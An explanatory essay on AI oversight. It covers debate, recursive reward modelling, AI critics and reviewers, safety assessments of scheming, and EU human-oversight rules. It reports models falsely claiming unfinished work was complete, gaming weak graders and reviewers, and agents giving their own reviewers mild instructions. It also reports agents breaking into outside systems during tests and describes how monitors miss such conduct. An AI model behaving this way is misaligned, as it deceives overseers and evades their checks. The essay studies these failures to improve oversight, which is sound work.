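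Greenblatt concedes that in many of his examples he can't tell a lack of ability from bad incentives. He found that Opus 4.6 left tasks unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, but he attributes most of the improvement to the newer model's ability to handle a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, up from 200,000.

A lack of ability explains why a model fails at a task, but not why it then reports success. Greenblatt's models often reported that work was unfinished as soon as he asked. This suggests that they already had the information, though the question may also have worked as a hint. He mentions that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes responded as if there must be one. Ruling this out would require asking the same question about finished work and measuring how often the model wrongly reports that it is incomplete.

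The controlled experiments are harder to explain by ability alone. Wen and colleagues' control models had the same starting point and the same kind of training, but with an accurate grader, and they misled the judges much less. In the o3 experiment, the two copies of the late model had the same abilities, but one broke its promise almost ten times as often. Most likely, limited ability causes many of the failures and training influences how the model presents them. More capable models will fail less often, but their remaining failures may be harder to notice unless the graders also improve.

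### Pressure to fix what users notice

Customers dislike false reports, so AI companies have a commercial reason to get rid of them, and there are signs of progress. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a comparison of how often models summarised their programming work dishonestly, taken from Anthropic's system card, the report published with a model. The rate was 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

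Greenblatt had predicted an improvement of this kind. In April he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, so a better score on a fixed test doesn't show whether he was right. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are extremely hard to check, where experts disagree and no program can judge the result.

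His reason is that companies can fix only what they notice. User complaints are also a check, and they too miss some errors. If a company keeps the training methods that lead to fewer complaints, it selects against the errors users discover and leaves the others in place. Greenblatt adds that this could favour models that still exploit weak graders in training but behave well wherever customers would notice.

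Commercial pressure therefore works better when errors eventually come to light. Faulty code may crash a customer's program months later, but the customer will still complain to the company that made the model. If a model leaves a decision out of the minutes of a meeting, the people who attended may forget it too, so nobody complains.

A company can look for such errors by thoroughly auditing a sample of outputs. But if it trains the model to do well in that audit, the audit becomes another grader, and the errors the audit misses will survive. To keep an independent measure, the company needs some tests that play no part in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which of its alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. It also warns that observing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

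## Oversight schemes that assume cheap checking

A developer who learns that her grader misses errors can switch to a better one, if one exists. Researchers in scalable oversight have proposed ways to build better graders for work that even experts struggle to judge. The developer can split the work into parts that people can judge, or have a second AI system argue against the first or review its output. Each method replaces a hard check with an easier one on a smaller question, so how well it works depends on how many errors the easier check misses.

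### Splitting a task into parts

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI helpers to assist people in evaluating other AI systems. Suppose a company wants to train a model to write 200-page studies of whether a new vaccine factory would be profitable. No manager can judge such a study in an afternoon, so the developers first train helpers on tasks that a person can judge unaided, such as finding a quoted price in its source or redoing the arithmetic in a table. The manager then uses the helpers' findings to rate the studies, and the developers use her ratings to train the model. That model can later help people evaluate even larger pieces of work.

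The scheme assumes that each part can be checked accurately and with little effort. Suppose a study has 20 parts, each with a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and the manager and her helpers miss 20% of these errors and correct the rest. About 18% of the finished studies will still contain at least one serious error (1 − 0.99²⁰). If they miss half of the errors, about 40% will.

Checking every part perfectly would still not be enough, because correct parts can be combined incorrectly. One part of the study may forecast sales in doses, while another gives the price of a pack of ten. If the summary multiplies the two numbers, it overstates revenue tenfold, even though both are correct. The developers could have the combination checked as a separate part, but whoever checks it would have to understand all the other parts, which is the effort the developers hoped to save.

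Bowkis and colleagues see a further difficulty with splitting up AI safety research, because some parts will still need a judgement on which experts disagree. For instance, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a more capable one. They still think splitting helps whenever each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how far this is true of safety research.

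### Debate and the judge's last question

In debate between two AI systems, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person or a weaker model acts as the judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject if the debaters narrow their disagreement to something she can easily check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program and the other reviews it:

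1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The programmer defends the function by going through it step by step.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, in which the program calls a library (a collection of ready-made functions).
4. The programmer cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library.

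The judge now only has to look up the version number.

Narrowing can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose one debater claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and the other disagrees. The first debater has to state a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They keep splitting the list this way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

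All of this depends on the judge's last check. If she misreads the version number, she rewards faulty code, and no earlier step can correct her mistake. Debaters in training could also learn to steer arguments towards questions that people tend to get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that always answers correctly, so their guarantees don't cover these errors.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

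In the example with the million numbers, the opponent can add up each half to find which total is wrong. In other cases, the opponent may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a computer can quickly establish whether a 1,000-digit number is prime. If it isn't, the quick test doesn't reveal the factors, and for a well-chosen number no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose a debater falsely claims that such a number is prime and splits the argument into 1,000 claims, each saying that a certain range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. To the judge, the opponent looks like a dishonest critic who attacks a correct argument and can't say what is wrong with it.

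Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, so narrowing would save much less work.

Their own solution, prover-estimator debate, changes what the opponent has to do:

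1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of them and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until the question is simple enough for a person.

In the prime number example, Bob can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't pick out a range where his estimate is clearly wrong. Bob therefore no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

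The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. If an argument needs 1,000 independent claims to be true, and each has a 99.9% chance, all are true only 37% of the time. The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. In software, she could provide enough overlapping tests that no single one is decisive. If she can find no stable argument, the judge rejects her claim even when it is true. The scheme rejects more true claims to avoid accepting false ones, which is sensible when a wrong answer could do great harm. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which resulted from how that preprint defined stability.

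### Experiments with judges

The theory of debate assumes that the debaters play well and that the judge answers simple questions correctly. Experiments test debate with real debaters and judges, and most compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary human feedback because the judge hears only from the system she is judging. *Confirmation bias* cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

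Debate has done best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of that benefit comes from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, and results have been mixed when she had the same information as they did. Two experiments compared human judges' accuracy before and after they read the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

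| Topic | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known developments | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped the judges in both experiments, while consultancy did not help in either. But the judges were still wrong about 30% of the time after debates on COVID-19 and 42% of the time after the other debates, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The comparison between debate and consultancy is also weaker in the second experiment, because the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance if the percentages come from groups of 92 and 80 people, as they appear to. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

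AI judges benefited less consistently. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite significant. When several copies of similar models discussed a debate, a minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Adding judges therefore does not always help, especially if they share the same weaknesses.

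Those experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested it as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the players nor the judge received the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

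Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The model trained with a critic also stayed near its peak. This matters more in practice than the small difference between the peaks, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

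Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long ones. The judge then rejected good solutions along with bad ones. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this exploitation, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. The result is encouraging evidence that debate can slow the rise in a grader's miss rate during training, at least on problems with a definite answer.

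### AI critics and reviewers

A developer can also use a critic without a debate. One AI produces the work, a second lists its faults, and a person or a third model decides. This scheme assumes that a fault is easy to confirm once the critic has pointed it out. As Leike argued, confirming a fault is often far easier than finding it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker AI judge on programming problems and grid puzzles. It compared five pairs of models with and without a critic. In three pairs, the critic reduced the judge's miss rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the false alarm rate stayed about the same. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

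In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference to the judge's overall performance. Elasky and colleagues found two reasons. These critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges often stopped checking for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. The students with gauges in front of them came to rely on a computer aid in a similar way. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but before using a critic, developers can test whether it is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge keeps checking for itself.

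Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found AI reviewers useful on fairly simple work, if he told them to be critical and to distrust the author's own description. On harder work he noticed four limits:

- When an AI agent starts its own reviewers, it sometimes gives them instructions that lead to a much milder review.
- Some write-ups persuade reviewers that an agent has achieved something when it hasn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.
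- A reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to real progress, partly because agents that cheat and exaggerate achieve less but appear to have done more.
- Reviewers miss much more cheating unless somebody tells them to look for it and describes the kind to expect.

Because of the last limit, a person has to know in advance what might be wrong, but people often want a reviewer to find problems they haven't thought of. Greenblatt also saw agents answer criticism with excuses, such as having left something for "future work", and AI reviewers often accepted these excuses. He doesn't report how often these reviewers missed problems.

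Newer models have related weaknesses. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on answer length set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model reported this as an important finding about the systems it was testing. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the set-up.

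Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard in the November round either. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer, because a model that judges work like its own may accept mistakes it would make itself. A developer can use a reviewer from a different company, but models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same mistakes.

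AI reviewers may be the only option when there is too much for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an independent investigation of about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse them, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI provided more complete data.

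Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how AI agents helped select about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access, and a scan of these found three incidents. The search had missed another set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered while preparing material for METR and which contained a fourth incident.

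Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The four also came from tests by the same outside partner, so finding them is only weak evidence that the scan detects other kinds of incidents.

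### Automating research on AI safety

Decomposition, debate and AI review matter most for a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. One generation of agents would help human researchers gather evidence on whether the next generation is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. The researchers would combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability of scheming. If the probability was low enough, they would use the new generation to help assess the one after it.

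Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. Their argument has six steps:

1. The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, so that a stated risk of 1% really is about 1%.
2. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, whether people or agents do it.
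4. These errors will probably be harder to find in the agents' research than in people's.
5. In most fields, later results expose such errors. Here, an assessment that is too optimistic could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone notices.
6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and developers can't achieve this by rewarding them for work that people approve of.

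Measuring what you care about is one of the hard tasks, because nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. That judgement may be hard to check even when the experiment is easy to check.

The other is combining correlated evidence. Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1% (odds of 1 to 1,024). But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. Then the probability is

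0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times higher, though no individual paper contains a mistake. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time can't find the problem, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that no one will know about some of the shared assumptions.

They expect agents to make this worse. Copies of the same model share their training, so they make many of the same mistakes. Agents can also produce far more papers than a human team, and some of their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

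Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. The first is generalisation, in which developers train agents on related tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. But somebody would still have to judge the new tests to confirm that the skill had carried over, and judging them is the original hard task. Developers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough that they could skip this check, or a better way of judging the hard task.

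The second way is scalable oversight, which includes debate and splitting tasks into parts. Existing versions assume that people can easily put the answers back together. A mathematical argument fails if one necessary step fails, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for combining such estimates.

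A defender of automation can reply that human research has the same faults and science has still made progress. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but answer that science relied on correcting its mistakes over time. The defender can also reply that developers can take small steps, so that they find mistakes while the systems are still too weak to do much harm. The plan does assume small steps, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that methods which work on today's models, whose misbehaviour is often obvious, may fail on models that exceed human ability.

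The fourth step has the least evidence. The paper gives good reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find, but it doesn't compare undetected errors in research done by AI with those in human research of similar difficulty. The point about correlated evidence doesn't depend on that comparison, because it applies to any large body of research whose studies share an assumption.

### A safety assessment that was hard to check

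AI companies already publish assessments that have to combine evidence in this way. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect. Evidence for the latter claim includes experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and tests of the current ones. Claude, the family of models the report covers, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

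In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), three METR researchers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

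Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic might have reached the same reassuring conclusion about more dangerous models. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public would not have seen those examples, however carefully they checked the argument.

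The researchers' own review was also limited. They call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

Other reviews show that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR was persuaded partly by its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

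METR again agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. More access therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgement but left the public less able to check it.

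The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra concludes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in its report, which says that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Specialists who read those warnings know that the assessment is hard to check, but it seems easy to check to someone who sees only a published report, an outside review and the words "low risk".

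### Human sign-off in law

Lawmakers also rely on people to catch AI errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants or assess loan applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system.

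The article also requires companies to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too readily on the output, which it calls automation bias. This is more realistic than assuming that anyone who signs off has checked carefully. But the article sets no maximum miss rate, and people who know about the bias may still miss errors when they have little time or nothing to compare the output with.

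For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. If each accepts 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 9% of them, but if the same lookalikes fool both people, that rate could be as high as 30%.

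Other articles of the law supplement Article 14 by requiring testing, record-keeping and an appropriate level of accuracy, and organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties should make human checks better, but most of them don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already come under other EU safety rules. Companies could use the time to plant errors in realistic cases and measure how many their overseers catch.

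### What can repair the assumption

Measuring the miss rate is harder for the work that scalable oversight is designed for, because nobody has a reliable answer key. Kenton and colleagues could see their judge getting worse only because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. Researchers can use tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, then measure whether a scheme such as debate brings the non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. They can also use research projects completed after the model's training cutoff, so the results are known but the model hasn't seen them.

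Both would give real miss rates, but only for tasks where somebody knows the answer. A scheme that helps a layperson judge medical claims as well as a doctor may not help a doctor judge claims that no human understands. The miss rate could also be much higher than the test measured if an AI deliberately hides its mistakes.

Some review mistakes become apparent later. A company can record what its reviewers decided about each code change and compare those decisions with the faults that customers report over the next year. If reviewers accepted 40 of the 50 changes that turned out to contain serious faults, they missed at least 80% of the serious faults that came to light. The record would still omit errors that no customer notices.

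Developers could also delay part of a model's reward until such results are known. Work that merely looks good would then earn less reward, but the delay slows training, and the method can't be used for irreversible catastrophes. Greenblatt also warns that a model that learns to care about rewards far in the future might tamper with the evidence that will determine them.

The remaining fix is to require work that people can check more easily. An agent could highlight the decisions that matter most, supply the raw data for each figure, or provide overlapping tests as in prover-estimator debate. Developers can train for this directly. Elasky and colleagues describe prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a smaller model can evaluate. They point out that these games reward clear reasoning more than true conclusions, so a developer still has to measure whether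 checkers miss fewer errors when the work is clearer.

For large bodies of research, Bowkis and colleagues propose what they call compactification. An agent would condense the lessons of hundreds of papers into a few new studies, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the developers would reward the first agent when the predictions were accurate. People could check a few studies thoroughly instead of skimming hundreds, and there would be fewer hidden connections between the studies. But if the original papers all share a false assumption, the new studies could share it too and still allow perfect predictions.
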